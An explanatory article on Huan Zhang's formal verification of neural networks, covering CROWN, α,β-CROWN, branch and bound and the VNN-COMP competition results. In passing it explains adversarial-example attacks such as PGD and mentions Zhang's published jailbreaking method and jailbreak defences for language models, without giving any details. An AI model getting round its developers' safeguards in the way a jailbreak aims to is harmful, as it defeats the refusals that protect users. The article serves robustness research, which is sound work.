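# Huan Zhang on formal verification and certified robustness of neural networks

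## Huan Zhang's work and his case for verifying neural networks

Huan Zhang is an assistant professor of electrical and computer engineering at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign (UIUC). He works on the formal verification of neural networks, which means proving mathematically how a network will behave over a whole range of inputs, whereas ordinary testing only shows how it behaved on the inputs tried. He completed his PhD at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) in 2020, held a postdoctoral post at Carnegie Mellon University from January 2021 to July 2023 and moved to Illinois that August, according to his UIUC staff profile, *Huan Zhang*. Cho-Jui Hsieh advised his doctorate and Zico Kolter supervised him at Carnegie Mellon; both have continued to publish with him. He has been a fellow of AI2050, a programme of the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences, since 2022, according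 to AI2050's profile, *Huan Zhang*. His best-known work is CROWN, a method he and four co-authors published in 2018 for bounding a network's output, and α,β-CROWN, the verifier (a program that attempts such proofs) that grew out of it. The team he leads has won the field's annual competition with α,β-CROWN every year since 2021, most recently in July 2026, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

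### From a failed attack to a proof

Zhang worked on attacks against neural networks before he worked on proofs about them. He and Pin-Yu Chen shared first authorship of a 2017 paper on fooling image classifiers. Zhang (2021) reused a picture from that paper in *Efficient and Provable Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, a talk from his Carnegie Mellon years. In the picture, a network correctly labels a photograph of a bagel, but after a change too faint for the eye to notice, it labels the photograph "grand piano". The altered photograph is an adversarial example, an input deliberately changed slightly so that a network gives a wrong output.

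Researchers proposed many defences, but stronger attacks tailored to each defence later broke a good number of them. A defence that had withstood every known attack could still fail against a new one, which is the practical motive for wanting a proof of robustness.

Verifying a network requires an exact statement to prove, called a specification. *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* (Singh, Laurel and colleagues, 2025), a monograph with Zhang among its eight authors, builds a specification from a precondition, which defines a set of inputs, and a postcondition, which defines the acceptable outputs. For the bagel classifier, the precondition might admit every image in which no pixel value differs from the original by more than a small number ε (epsilon), and the postcondition would be that the network outputs "bagel". The images that the precondition admits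 make up the perturbation set. There are too many to test one by one, since even if the photograph had only a thousand pixel values, and each could only rise or fall by ε, the number of combinations would have 302 digits.

The question can be answered by finding a minimum. Let f(x) be the classifier's score for "bagel" on image x minus its highest score for anything else, so that f is positive whenever the classifier answers "bagel". Let f* be the lowest value of f over the perturbation set. The set contains no adversarial examples if f* is positive and at least one if f* is negative.

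An attack gives an upper bound on f*. The usual choice, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts at or near the original photograph, works out which small change to the pixels lowers f fastest, makes that change, moves the image back into the perturbation set if it has left it, and repeats. If the lowest value it reaches is 0.7, the network still answers "bagel" for every image the search tried, but the search may have stopped at a local minimum while f falls to −0.2 elsewhere in the set. A successful attack proves that the network can be fooled by producing an image it misclassifies, but a failed attack doesn't prove that no such image exists.

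A verifier computes a lower bound, a number that f cannot fall below anywhere in the set. If that number is 0.3, no attack can succeed within the set, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. If it is −0.5, we know only that f* lies between −0.5 and 0.7, so the classifier may or may not be safe. Zhang's talk explains this in terms of distance. An adversarial example at some distance from the photograph limits how far the classifier's safe region can extend. A verifier, run repeatedly with different values of ε, finds a distance within which the classifier is certainly safe. Better attacks and better verifiers both narrow the gap between these two distances, which is presumably why Zhang has kept working on both. The abstract of a lecture he gave on arriving in Illinois, Illinois ECE's *Faculty Spotlight* (2023), presents adversarial testing as the complementary problem of disproving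 that a system is trustworthy.

How far anyone can rely on a verifier depends on whether it is sound and complete. A sound verifier never declares a false property proved, and a complete one settles every question, given enough time. An incomplete verifier may answer "unknown". Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that answered "unknown" to everything would be sound, but completeness is much harder. Many networks are built from ReLUs, the common activation function that passes positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Even for these networks, the robustness question is NP-complete, which means no known algorithm answers every case in a time that stays manageable as the network grows. In 2021 Zhang said that exact methods took hours, even on small networks. The best current verifiers are incomplete in general, according to Singh and colleagues, although any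 proof they produce still holds.

In practice, a verifier has three possible answers. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, a tutorial that Zhang co-wrote, label them "verified", "falsified" and "unknown". Each problem in the annual competition consists of a network, a specification and a time limit, so even a verifier that is complete in theory can run out of time.

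When a sound verifier proves the bagel specification, the classifier has certified robustness at that photograph, which means that no allowed change to the input alters its decision. The certificate applies to one photograph and one ε, so each new photograph needs its own. Singh and colleagues call such properties local. Global properties, which do not depend on a particular test input, give stronger guarantees, but they are hard to write for images because a single pixel has no meaning of its own that a rule could refer to.

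Researchers therefore summarize a classifier's robustness by its verified accuracy, the share of test images that the network labels correctly and a verifier also certifies. Zhang's 2021 talk gives figures for a handwritten-digit classifier that his group had trained with verification in mind. With pixel values running from 0 to 1 and ε at 0.3, accuracy under PGD attack was 93.95% and verified accuracy was 92.98%. Accuracy under the worst possible attack must lie between these two figures. With ε at 0.4, the gap was wider, at 90.53% and 87.94%. On a reduced version of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand categories, verified accuracy was below 10%. These results are five years old, but they show why verified accuracy means little without the task and ε.

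### What Zhang wants proofs for

Zhang explained why he thinks verifying neural networks matters in a 2024 *Community Perspective* interview with his funder, AI2050. The funder's introduction likens formal verification to writing a mathematical proof for each AI system. Zhang describes it more narrowly, as finding a rigorous proof that a network's behaviour satisfies its specification. His example is an aircraft control system with a proof that the flight stays safe when sensor readings deviate by a small, unanticipated amount. Each neuron usually becomes one variable in the proof, which is why he calls a network of millions of neurons "rather big". He said the limit had been a few hundred neurons five years earlier.

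When the interviewer asked whether the verifier would run inside a car or at the company that makes it, Zhang said it would run at the company before the network goes into production, much as developers test and verify other software before they deliver it. He made the same comparison in October 2024 for a university article on his team's fourth competition win, *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification* (Wyllie, 2024). The article also quotes him on the value of formal guarantees for self-driving vehicles, medical diagnosis and financial trading, where a wrong output could do serious harm.

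The software analogy seems right about when to check a network, but it is less helpful about what to check, because somebody has to decide what "correct" means for a network that learned its task from examples. Singh and colleagues describe a development cycle in which an expert in the application writes specifications after training and a verifier checks whether the network meets them. If too few hold, the developers repair the network and check again. After release, they watch for inputs unlike the training data. If they find any, the expert writes new specifications and the developers repair the network again. Release may require only that a significant fraction of the specifications hold, which is much looser than requiring one proof per system and probably closer to what a company could do.

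Zhang calls formal verification "overkill" for advertising and product recommendation, given how much work a guarantee takes. For an aircraft or a medical device he calls it essential, because of safety needs or regulatory requirements. He also claims that a lack of verification tools would keep AI out of such mission-critical systems. This looks doubtful as a prediction, since driving and medical systems already use neural networks, as Zhou, Chavez and colleagues on his own team note in their NeurIPS 2025 slides for *Clip-and-Verify*. The claim is easier to defend as a view about what ought to happen, namely that testing alone does not justify relying on such a system. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues argue along those lines in the slides, and so do Li and colleagues, who hold that good empirical performance is insufficient for driving, robotics and power systems.

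The interviewer also raised bias, since Zhang had helped to organise two workshops on socially responsible machine learning. Zhang answered that verification can give rigorous guarantees of fairness as well as of robustness and safety, but he did not say how. Singh and colleagues describe a fair network as one whose output does not depend too much on a legally protected attribute such as gender or race. One could specify, for example, that the network's scores for any two loan applicants who differ only in gender must differ by less than some fixed amount. A verifier could then look for a pair that breaks the rule, or prove that none exists. The proof would hold only for that definition of fairness. An applicant's occupation or postcode might still stand in for the protected attribute, and choosing a definition that deals with this is not a mathematical problem.

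Other people describe the work in larger terms than Zhang usually does. Wyllie's article for the university says that the field aims to prove that a network behaves as intended "in all possible scenarios", and that Zhang's team aims for "guaranteed safe AI" in mission-critical domains. A proof covers only the scenarios that its precondition allows, which may be a very small part of those a deployed system encounters. Zhang himself is not always careful about such limits. He told the university that verification can formally guarantee "correct outputs", without adding that a specification has to define which outputs are correct, and one of the *Clip-and-Verify* slides has the heading "We Need Provably Safe AI". The example on that slide is modest. The team must prove that a quadrotor, a small drone with four rotors, can steady itself from any starting point in a given set.

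Zhang's public record concerns systems of this kind and doesn't establish his position on more advanced AI, catastrophic risk or how governments should regulate the technology. In the interview, he mentions regulation only in the phrase "regulatory requirements". He also works on language models, but mostly without formal verification. The publication list on his homepage, *Huan Zhang (UIUC)*, includes a method for jailbreaking them (getting a model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse), a defence against jailbreaks for models that also take images, and a study of sentiment bias in generated text. In *Formal and Empirical Robustness of Control Systems and LLMs*, Hsieh (2025) describes a joint project with Zhang that uses formal verification for control systems and empirical evaluation for language models.

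### The claims that need testing

One of the three claims Zhang's case depends on is that proofs reach a useful scale. He describes that scale as "millions of neurons," but the difficulty of a proof also depends on the width of the perturbation set, how the developers trained the network, and how long people are willing to wait. The design of α,β-CROWN largely addresses this problem, and the competition tests the tool on networks and specifications that other groups have chosen.

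People must also be able to trust the proofs. Even if an algorithm is sound on paper, the program that implements it may have bugs, and it rounds its arithmetic, so its certificates could be wrong. A verifier that wrongly declares a network safe could do more harm than having no verifier, since its users would stop looking for flaws. The competition can reveal such errors because several verifiers attempt the same problems and their answers sometimes conflict.

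The remaining claim is that the properties a verifier proves cover what matters for safety. An imperceptible change to a photograph of a bagel is easy to specify, but it may not be what goes wrong on a road. The abstract of Zhang's *CAREER* grant from the US National Science Foundation, which runs from August 2026 to July 2031, gives the example of proving that a self-driving car cannot steer into an obstacle "under modeled operating ...". Such a proof doesn't cover anything the model leaves out. Singh and colleagues also worry that a network can meet its specification for bad reasons. When they compared proofs for networks trained in different ways, those for conventionally trained networks relied on image features unrelated to what a person would look for. Zhang's work on reinforcement learning and control is the best place to examine coverage, because its specifications concern what a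 machine does over time, such as whether a drone settles or falls.

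## How CROWN and α,β-CROWN prove bounds on a network's output

Proving robustness requires a positive lower bound on f. α,β-CROWN computes such bounds with a stack of algorithms that Zhang and his co-authors have published since 2018. The oldest, CROWN, is fast, but its bound is often too low to prove anything. Most of the later work raises that bound without losing much speed. A two-neuron network is enough to show how nearly all of these algorithms work.

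The network has two inputs, x1 and x2, which can each take any value from −1 to 1. One neuron receives z1 = x1 + x2 and the other receives z2 = x1 − x2. Each applies a ReLU, and the output is

f = 2.5 − ReLU(z1) − ReLU(z2).

We want to prove that f > 0 for every allowed input. This is true because the minimum of f is 0.5, at x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.

The crudest method is interval arithmetic, which computes the range of each quantity separately. Both z1 and z2 lie between −2 and 2, so each ReLU outputs at most 2, and f is at least 2.5 − 2 − 2 = −1.5. This bound is correct but too loose to be useful, because it allows both neurons to output 2 at once. That is impossible, since z1 = 2 requires x2 = 1 and z2 = 2 requires x2 = −1.

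### CROWN

CROWN does better because it tracks how each neuron depends on the inputs. As described in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018), it first computes a range [l, u] for the input of every neuron. In the first layer this takes only simple arithmetic. For a neuron in a deeper layer, CROWN treats that neuron as the output and runs the whole procedure on the layers before it.

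CROWN then encloses each activation between two straight lines that are valid over the neuron's range. If l ≥ 0 or u ≤ 0, the ReLU is already a straight line over that range. The difficult neurons are the "unstable" ones, with l < 0 < u, whose ranges include the kink. For these neurons, the upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph and is u(z − l)/(u − l). The lower line is αz, with any slope α from 0 to 1. The 2018 paper sets α = 1 if u ≥ |l| and α = 0 otherwise, which minimizes the area between the line and the ReLU. In the example, l = −2 and u = 2, so the upper line is z/2 + 1.

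Next, CROWN works backwards from the output and replaces each ReLU with a line that can only make f smaller. If the ReLU has a positive weight, that is the lower line, and if it has a negative weight, it is the upper line. Both weights in the example are −1, so

f ≥ 2.5 − (z1/2 + 1) − (z2/2 + 1) = 0.5 − (z1 + z2)/2 = 0.5 − x1.

The x2 terms cancel, which interval arithmetic did not account for. In a deeper network, CROWN repeats the substitution layer by layer until only the inputs remain.

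The remaining function is linear, so we can find its minimum by setting each input separately to whichever end of its range makes the function smallest. If the function is a·x + c and each input may differ from its value in x₀ by at most ε, the minimum is a·x₀ + c − ε(|a₁| + … + |aₙ|). Here it is −0.5, at x1 = 1. CROWN has improved the bound by 1, which is still not enough to prove the claim.

The same method works for any activation that two lines can enclose, including the smooth S-shaped functions tanh and sigmoid, for which the lines are tangents and chords. Fast-Lin, an earlier method that Zhang also co-developed, handled only ReLUs and gave both lines the same slope. CROWN lets the slopes differ, which allowed Zhang and colleagues to certify values of ε up to 26% larger. On a seven-layer network for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, the average certified ε rose from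 0.00134 to 0.00169, which is still a very small change to each pixel. CROWN took about a minute on one CPU core for a network of over 10,000 neurons, while Reluplex, an exact method, could at the time take several hours for a network of 300 neurons.

CROWN's original code covered only plain layered networks. The team later built auto_LiRPA, a library that computes the same kind of bound for convolutional and recurrent networks, transformers and other architectures, and runs on GPUs. α,β-CROWN still computes its bounds with this library, according to the team's description in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

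### Splitting the problem into cases

When the bound is below zero and no attack has found a counterexample, the verifier can divide the problem and try again on each part. This is branch and bound, a standard optimisation technique that other researchers had already adapted to neural networks. For a ReLU network, it is natural to branch on the sign of an unstable neuron's input, because the ReLU is linear on either side of zero.

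In the example, suppose that z1 ≤ 0. Then ReLU(z1) = 0 and only the other neuron needs its upper line, so f ≥ 1.5 − z2/2, which is at least 0.5 because z2 ≤ 2. That case is proved. If z1 ≥ 0, then ReLU(z1) = z1, and the bound becomes 1.5 − 1.5x1 − 0.5x2, which still falls to −0.5 at x1 = x2 = 1. The verifier therefore splits this case again:

- If z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≥ 0, then f = 2.5 − z1 − z2 = 2.5 − 2x1, which is at least 0.5.
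- If z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≤ 0, then f = 2.5 − z1 = 2.5 − x1 − x2, which is also at least 0.5.

The three proved cases cover every input, so f > 0 throughout. A network with n unstable neurons could produce up to 2ⁿ cases, although the verifier finishes most branches long before it has split every neuron. Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so the success of branch and bound in practice depends on how tight the bounds are, how quickly the verifier can compute them and which neuron it splits next.

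Earlier verifiers usually computed the bound for each case by linear programming (LP), which maximizes or minimizes a linear function under linear constraints. LP solvers give fairly tight bounds but are slow and hard to run in parallel. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) used CROWN-style bounds for most of this work and processed hundreds of cases at once on a GPU. On the deepest of its three CIFAR-10 networks, the average time per problem fell from 2,855 seconds with a basic LP-based verifier to 82 seconds, and the share of problems that exceeded the one-hour limit fell from 54% to 1.6%.

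### Tuning the bound with α and β

Part of that gain came from α-CROWN, the same paper's method for choosing the slopes of the lower lines. The example so far has used only upper lines, but lower lines are needed to bound the minimum of ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2) on the same box, which is 0. CROWN sets both slopes to 1 because u = |l|, which gives the bound z1 + z2 = 2x1 ≥ −2. If both slopes are α instead, the bound is −2α, which rises to the exact minimum as α falls to 0.

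α-CROWN finds better slopes by gradient ascent, which repeatedly adjusts every slope a little in the direction that raises the bound. Every α from 0 to 1 is safe. When z is positive, αz is no greater than z, and when z is negative, αz is no greater than zero, so the line never rises above the ReLU. The search can stop after a few steps, or settle on slopes that are not the best, and the result will be a looser bound but never a false one.

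The slopes also affect the ranges [l, u] of neurons in later layers, and narrower ranges bring the enclosing lines closer together. An LP solver has to treat those ranges as fixed, because the problem would no longer be linear if they were variables. Xu and colleagues found that α-CROWN could therefore produce tighter bounds than an LP that used CROWN's initial ranges.

α-CROWN has a weakness once splitting begins. In the case z1 ≥ 0, it correctly replaces ReLU(z1) with z1, but then looks for the minimum over the whole box, including inputs for which z1 is negative. That did no harm in the example. In general it loosens the bounds, and it can leave the verifier unable to decide a case even after every unstable neuron has been split. Xu and colleagues had to call an LP solver occasionally to keep their verifier complete.

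Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) removed that need in *Beta-CROWN* by building the split into the bound. Suppose substitution has left the function 2x1 + 3x2. Its minimum on the box is −5, at x1 = x2 = −1, but this point is outside the case z1 ≥ 0, which requires x1 + x2 ≥ 0. β-CROWN subtracts β(x1 + x2) from the function, where β ≥ 0. For every input in the case, the subtracted term is nonnegative, so the new function is never larger than the original. The new function's minimum over the whole box is therefore a valid lower bound for the case. With β = 2 the new function is x2, and the bound is −1. This is exact, since x1 = 1 and x2 = −1 satisfies the constraint and gives −1 in the original function. With β = 1 the bound would be −3, which is weaker but still valid.

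Each split neuron has its own β, which enters the calculation when the backward substitution reaches that neuron. Gradient ascent tunes all the αs and βs together. If no input satisfies all the splits, the bound can grow without limit as the βs increase, and the verifier can discard the case. Wang and colleagues proved that branch and bound with β-CROWN is sound and complete for ReLU networks.

This design suits GPUs well. Computing a bound consists mostly of matrix multiplications, much like running the network, and the verifier can process many cases in parallel, each with its own αs and βs, without fully optimizing those values. Wang and colleagues compared β-CROWN with BaBSR, an LP-based verifier, on 100 problems for a CIFAR-10 network, using the same rule for choosing splits. BaBSR's published results showed an average of 2,368 seconds per problem, with 36% unfinished after an hour.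 β-CROWN averaged 226 seconds and left 6% unfinished. It was faster even though it worked through about 510,000 cases per problem, against BaBSR's 1,000 or so, because it processed each case much more quickly.

### The limit of treating neurons one at a time

Better slopes could not have improved CROWN's original bound of −0.5 in the two-neuron example. For an unstable ReLU, the upper line and the two extreme lower lines, with slopes 0 and 1, form a triangle. This triangle is the smallest convex region (one without dents) that contains the ReLU's graph. At x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, both neurons receive 1 and should output 1, but each triangle allows an output of 1.5. If both outputs are 1.5, then f = −0.5, and constraints that apply to one neuron at a time cannot rule this out.

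Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, studied how much this matters in larger networks. Zhang was a co-author, and CROWN was one of the methods to which the limit applied. They showed that a large family of verifiers could do no better than the best bound obtainable from the triangles, then spent more than 22 CPU-years computing that bound exactly. On handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, with networks trained normally or on adversarial examples, the smallest ε at which an attack succeeded was still 1.5 to 5 times the largest ε they could certify. (This part of the study used only ten images per collection.)

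The attack might have missed some adversarial examples, so an exact solver gives a better comparison. For one small network trained on adversarial examples, with ε at 0.1, the attack fooled the classifier on 15.9% of test images, while the best triangle-based bound showed only that the true figure was at most 61.6%. An exact solver given an hour per image lowered that bound to 34.4%, so a good part of the gap came from the relaxation. The gap was much smaller for networks trained to be easy to verify. For one of these, at the same ε, the triangle-based bound was 17.2% and the exact answer was 14.5%.

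The limit applies to relaxations that use only the single number z entering each ReLU. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) overcame it while still treating neurons one at a time, by relaxing each ReLU together with the weighted sum that feeds it. Branch and bound also overcomes it, as the three cases above show. Zhang's group kept branch and bound and looked for ways to use less of it.

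### Cutting planes, other activations and clipping

A cutting plane is an extra linear constraint that every real behaviour of the network satisfies but that rules out some of the impossible behaviours the relaxation allows. In the example, one such constraint is ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2) ≤ 1 + x1. It holds at the four corners of the box and, because the left side is convex, everywhere between them. The two upper lines allow the sum to be as high as 2 + x1. Adding the cut raises CROWN's bound from 0.5 − x1 to 1.5 − x1, which is at least 0.5, and so proves the claim without splitting.

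GCP-CROWN lets bound propagation include such constraints. *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (2022), with Zhang as first author, obtained the cuts from a mixed-integer programming solver, which handles optimisation problems where some variables must be whole numbers. Each cut has its own multiplier, which works like β, and the bound is sound as long as the cuts are valid. In later tests by Zhou and colleagues on oval22, a set of problems from the annual competition, β-CROWN verified 66.7% and GCP-CROWN 83.3%.

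The solver became a bottleneck on larger networks. BICCOS, which the group described in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025), gets its cuts from the branch-and-bound search. If the verifier has proved the case in which one neuron is active and another inactive, no counterexample can have that combination, and a cut can exclude it from the rest of the search. BICCOS also tries to drop splits that the proof didn't need, so that the cut rules out more. This works on networks with 14.4 to 31.6 million parameters, where GCP-CROWN with solver-generated cuts cannot run. The gains at that size are modest, however. On the competition's Tiny ImageNet problems, which use photographs in 200 categories, Zhou and colleagues measured an increase from 67.5% verified with β-CROWN to 69.0% with BICCOS. (Parameters are the network's adjustable numbers,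 and there are usually far more of them than neurons, so these sizes are not directly comparable with Zhang's "millions of neurons".)

GenBaB, which Zhouxing Shi developed with Zhang and four others, extends branch and bound beyond ReLUs. A smooth function such as sigmoid has no kink to split at, so GenBaB can divide a neuron's range at other points and draw closer-fitting lines on each part. This matters for transformers, which use several nonlinear operations other than ReLU. Zhou and colleagues tested α,β-CROWN on a small vision transformer from the GenBaB paper, and it verified 59% of the problems before they added their own improvement. The model has about 76,000 parameters, far fewer than transformers in commercial use.

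That improvement, Clip-and-Verify (2025), updates the ranges of neurons with little computation by using linear constraints that the verifier has already worked out. β-CROWN can in principle tighten the range of every neuron in every case, but there are so many neurons that earlier implementations computed most of the ranges once at the start and kept them.

The two-neuron example shows why this helps. CROWN's first result was f ≥ 0.5 − x1, which proves that f is positive wherever x1 < 0.5. Only the strip from x1 = 0.5 to x1 = 1 remains unproved, so the verifier can clip away the rest of the box. On this strip, z1 and z2 range from −0.5 to 2 instead of −2 to 2, and the upper line becomes 0.8z + 0.4. Substituting again gives f ≥ 1.7 − 1.6x1, which is at least 0.1 on the strip, so the verifier proves the claim without any splits or cuts.

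The example resembles "relaxed clipping", which shrinks the input box and then updates every neuron's range from the smaller box. "Complete clipping" applies the constraints directly to selected neurons, which gives tighter ranges but takes more computation. Zhou and colleagues wrote a GPU routine for this step that took 0.0028 seconds per round, against 2.47 seconds for a leading LP solver that they stopped after ten iterations. On a set of control problems from the competition, complete clipping cut the number of cases by 96%, from 142 million to 5.3 million, but reduced the running time only from 115 to 84 seconds. On another set, about networks used inside computer systems, it halved the number of cases but took 80% longer. Reducing the number of cases therefore doesn't reliably shorten the running time, although it can determine whether a very hard problem finishes at all.

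In *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026) have the verifier try two levels of splits for a shortlist of neurons before choosing one. It does this only near the start of the search, where a bad choice does the most harm. They report up to 57% more solved problems in tests with α,β-CROWN and Marabou, a competing verifier. In Marabou, the trial splits also produce tighter ranges that the verifier can keep. These aren't guaranteed to help α,β-CROWN, because a narrower range may change the slope that CROWN chooses for a neuron and make the final bound looser.

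Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report the larger gain, in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*. They limit the overall Euclidean size of a change, which makes the perturbation set a ball instead of a box. α-CROWN encloses the possible inputs to each layer in a box, which fits a ball badly in many dimensions. In n dimensions, the box's corners are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, or about 55 times for a CIFAR-10 image. The new method tracks how each layer stretches and rotates the set, and chooses its lines to fit the resulting shape. On five MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, it improved verified accuracy over the best existing methods by 17% to 57.5%, and by 27% to 63.5% with branch and bound. Zhang co-authored both 2026 papers, so neither is an outside challenge to his approach, but this one shows how loose α-CROWN's bounds can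 be when the perturbation set is not a box.

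## The verification competition as a test of scale and correctness

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), held every year since 2020, is the main outside test of Zhang's verifier. Teams submit their tools, and the organisers run them on a common set of problems. All the networks are in the ONNX file format and all the specifications are in VNN-LIB. The organisers rent machines of equal cost from Amazon, and each team picks the type that suits its tool.

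A tool earns 10 points for a correct answer, whether a proof or a counterexample. It earns nothing if it runs out of time or answers "unknown", and loses 150 points for a wrong answer, so a tool that guessed would have to be right about 94% of the time to break even. The organisers group related problems into benchmarks and rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scores 100. A benchmark of 12 problems therefore counts for as much as one of 1,080.

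Usually nobody knows the right answers in advance. When two tools disagree, the one reporting a violation has to supply an input, and the organisers run the network on it to check whether it violates the specification. If it does, every tool that reported a proof loses points. If no tool finds a counterexample, a reported proof counts as correct.

The entrants have considerable influence over the test. According to the VNN-COMP website, teams may propose benchmarks, and the tool developers vote on them. Benchmarks with votes from at least half of the developers enter the regular track, and the rest go into an extended one. Teams also choose their tools' settings before the organisers publish the final problems, as Kaulen and colleagues explain. In 2026 Zhang's team proposed seven of the 24 regular benchmarks, one of them with collaborators at Northeastern University. This doesn't seem to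 have decided the result, because the runner-up outscored α,β-CROWN on those seven by 646 points to 644.

### Six wins and a close second

In 2024, α,β-CROWN won for the fourth year in a row and came first on all 21 benchmarks, according to Wyllie. In 2025 it finished ahead of NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, and PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List. In 2026 it faced twelve other tools and scored 2344.0 of a possible 2400 in the regular track. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems, 1,982 with proofs and 1,182 with counterexamples, and the organisers marked one of its answers incorrect. It also won the extended track.

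A newcomer called Vibecheck came second with 2278.6 points, settling 3,108 problems with no incorrect answers. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It combines several known techniques, including α-CROWN-style optimisation of slopes, with a GPU-based branch-and-bound solver that they describe as "maybe new". More than half of its 65-point deficit came from one benchmark, on traffic-sign classifiers whose weights are mostly limited to +1 and −1. α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples there and Vibecheck found 22, while no tool proved any property.

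So two people with a coding agent nearly matched the performance of software that Zhang's team had been developing since 2020. But Bak is one of the competition's general chairs and had already built a verifier called nnenum, which finished eleventh in 2026. Zhang's methods and code were public, and so were many of the benchmarks, which the organisers had carried over from earlier years. The result suggests that it is now much easier to catch up with a better implementation, and that the published algorithms are the more lasting contribution. I don't think it shows that an agent could have invented CROWN.

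Another 2026 entry, SuperSimple, gives some idea of how much the later algorithms add. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University deliberately kept it basic. It runs a PGD attack, then CROWN and α-CROWN from the auto_LiRPA library, and stops if neither proves the property. It settled 1,551 problems, nearly half the total, but about two thirds of these were settled by counterexamples. It produced 544 proofs, compared with 1,982 for α,β-CROWN. Much of that difference presumably comes from branch and bound, which SuperSimple doesn't use.

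### What "millions of neurons" means

The largest network in the competition is VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Its standard layout has about 13.6 million ReLUs, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties set for it. Zhang's claim that verification reaches "millions of neurons" is therefore literally true. But a network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify, as these results from Ladner and colleagues show.

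| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Problems α,β-CROWN settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet16 (photographs) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
| TLLVerifyBench (synthetic functions) | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
| Tiny ImageNet (photographs) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 |
| ViT (vision transformers) | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| safeNLP (sentence classifiers) | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 |

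With only two inputs, a verifier can cut the whole input region into small squares and bound the network on each. That is no help with an image. The vision transformers are tiny by comparison with VGGNet16, but their attention layers are much harder to enclose between straight lines. (Zhang's team had also removed the problems that a CROWN-like method could easily prove, so the success rate on ordinary images would be higher.)

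The size of the perturbation set matters at least as much. Some of the VGGNet16 specifications allow changes to a single pixel, while others allow changes to every pixel. Another benchmark, MetaRoom, concerns a robot's camera and uses networks of up to 7.4 million parameters. α,β-CROWN settled 99 of the 100 MetaRoom problems, but they allow camera movements on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre or a quarter of a thousandth of a degree, far less than a moving robot's camera would shake.

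In the safeNLP benchmark, a language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a classifier with one hidden layer sorts the embeddings into two classes. The verifier checks only the classifier, not the language model. One such classifier recognises when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human. Each specification uses the smallest box that contains the embeddings of several rewordings of a sentence, and the verifier has to prove that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. Other rewordings of the sentence may have embeddings outside the box, so the proof may not cover them. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 662 of the 1,080 boxes, but a point in a box need not correspond to any sentence that a person could write.

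Complete verification can take too long even on fairly small image classifiers. Kaulen tested six networks that he had trained to be certifiably robust, using 10,000 test images for each. α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds per image and ran out of time on 2,994 of the 60,000 problems, or 5%. Timeouts were most common on a wide CIFAR-10 classifier with ε at 2/255, where they affected 14.3% of problems. Its verified accuracy was 60.3%, against 66.0% for a narrower network with the same ε. If every timeout had ended in a proof, the figures would have been 74.6% and 72.6%. The results therefore don't establish which of the two networks was more robust, although such comparisons are one of the main uses of verified accuracy.

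Memory is another constraint. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) write that standard implementations of CROWN and α-CROWN keep the network's weights and the coefficients of the enclosing lines on a single GPU. They adapted α,β-CROWN's library to spread these over several GPUs, as developers do when they train large models. In *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, Duong et al., the team behind NeuralSAT, instead break a verification problem into a sequence of smaller ones, each of which relies on assumptions about the rest of the network. Of 140 properties of seven networks, their method verified nearly seven times as many as existing verifiers could.

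### Language models

Nobody in the competition verifies a large language model, and CROWN does badly on even a small part of an old one. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tested several methods on the attention mechanism in the first layer of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. With ε at 0.005, CROWN certified 0.2% of cases, while the paper's own method certified 85.4%. The 85.4% figure needs some caution, because only 44.8% of cases in the same test appeared stable under random sampling and PGD. A valid proof rules out every successful attack, so either the two percentages measure different properties or one of them is wrong. Stable attention in one layer also does not guarantee anything about what the model writes. NeuralSAT's developers are working on GPT models too. Ladner and colleagues cite the developers' 2026 paper on a method called ZonoGPT, whose title presents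 it as a step "towards" verifying large ones.

Zhang's own group uses other methods for large models. *Steering Away from Harm*, presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2025, is an empirical defence of vision-language models against jailbreaks, so it carries no guarantee against new attacks. Another project, SVIP, does verification in a different sense. It checks whether a provider used the model a customer asked for, not whether the model's answers are safe.

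### Whether the proofs are correct

The competition checks proofs only indirectly, so one wrong answer in more than 3,000 is weaker evidence of a sound method than it seems. SobolBox, one of the 2026 entries, samples a network's outputs, searches for the extremes, and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation. Its developer calls these results "high-confidence but unsound". The organisers still counted 204 of them as correct, because they matched the other tools' answers or nobody produced a counterexample.

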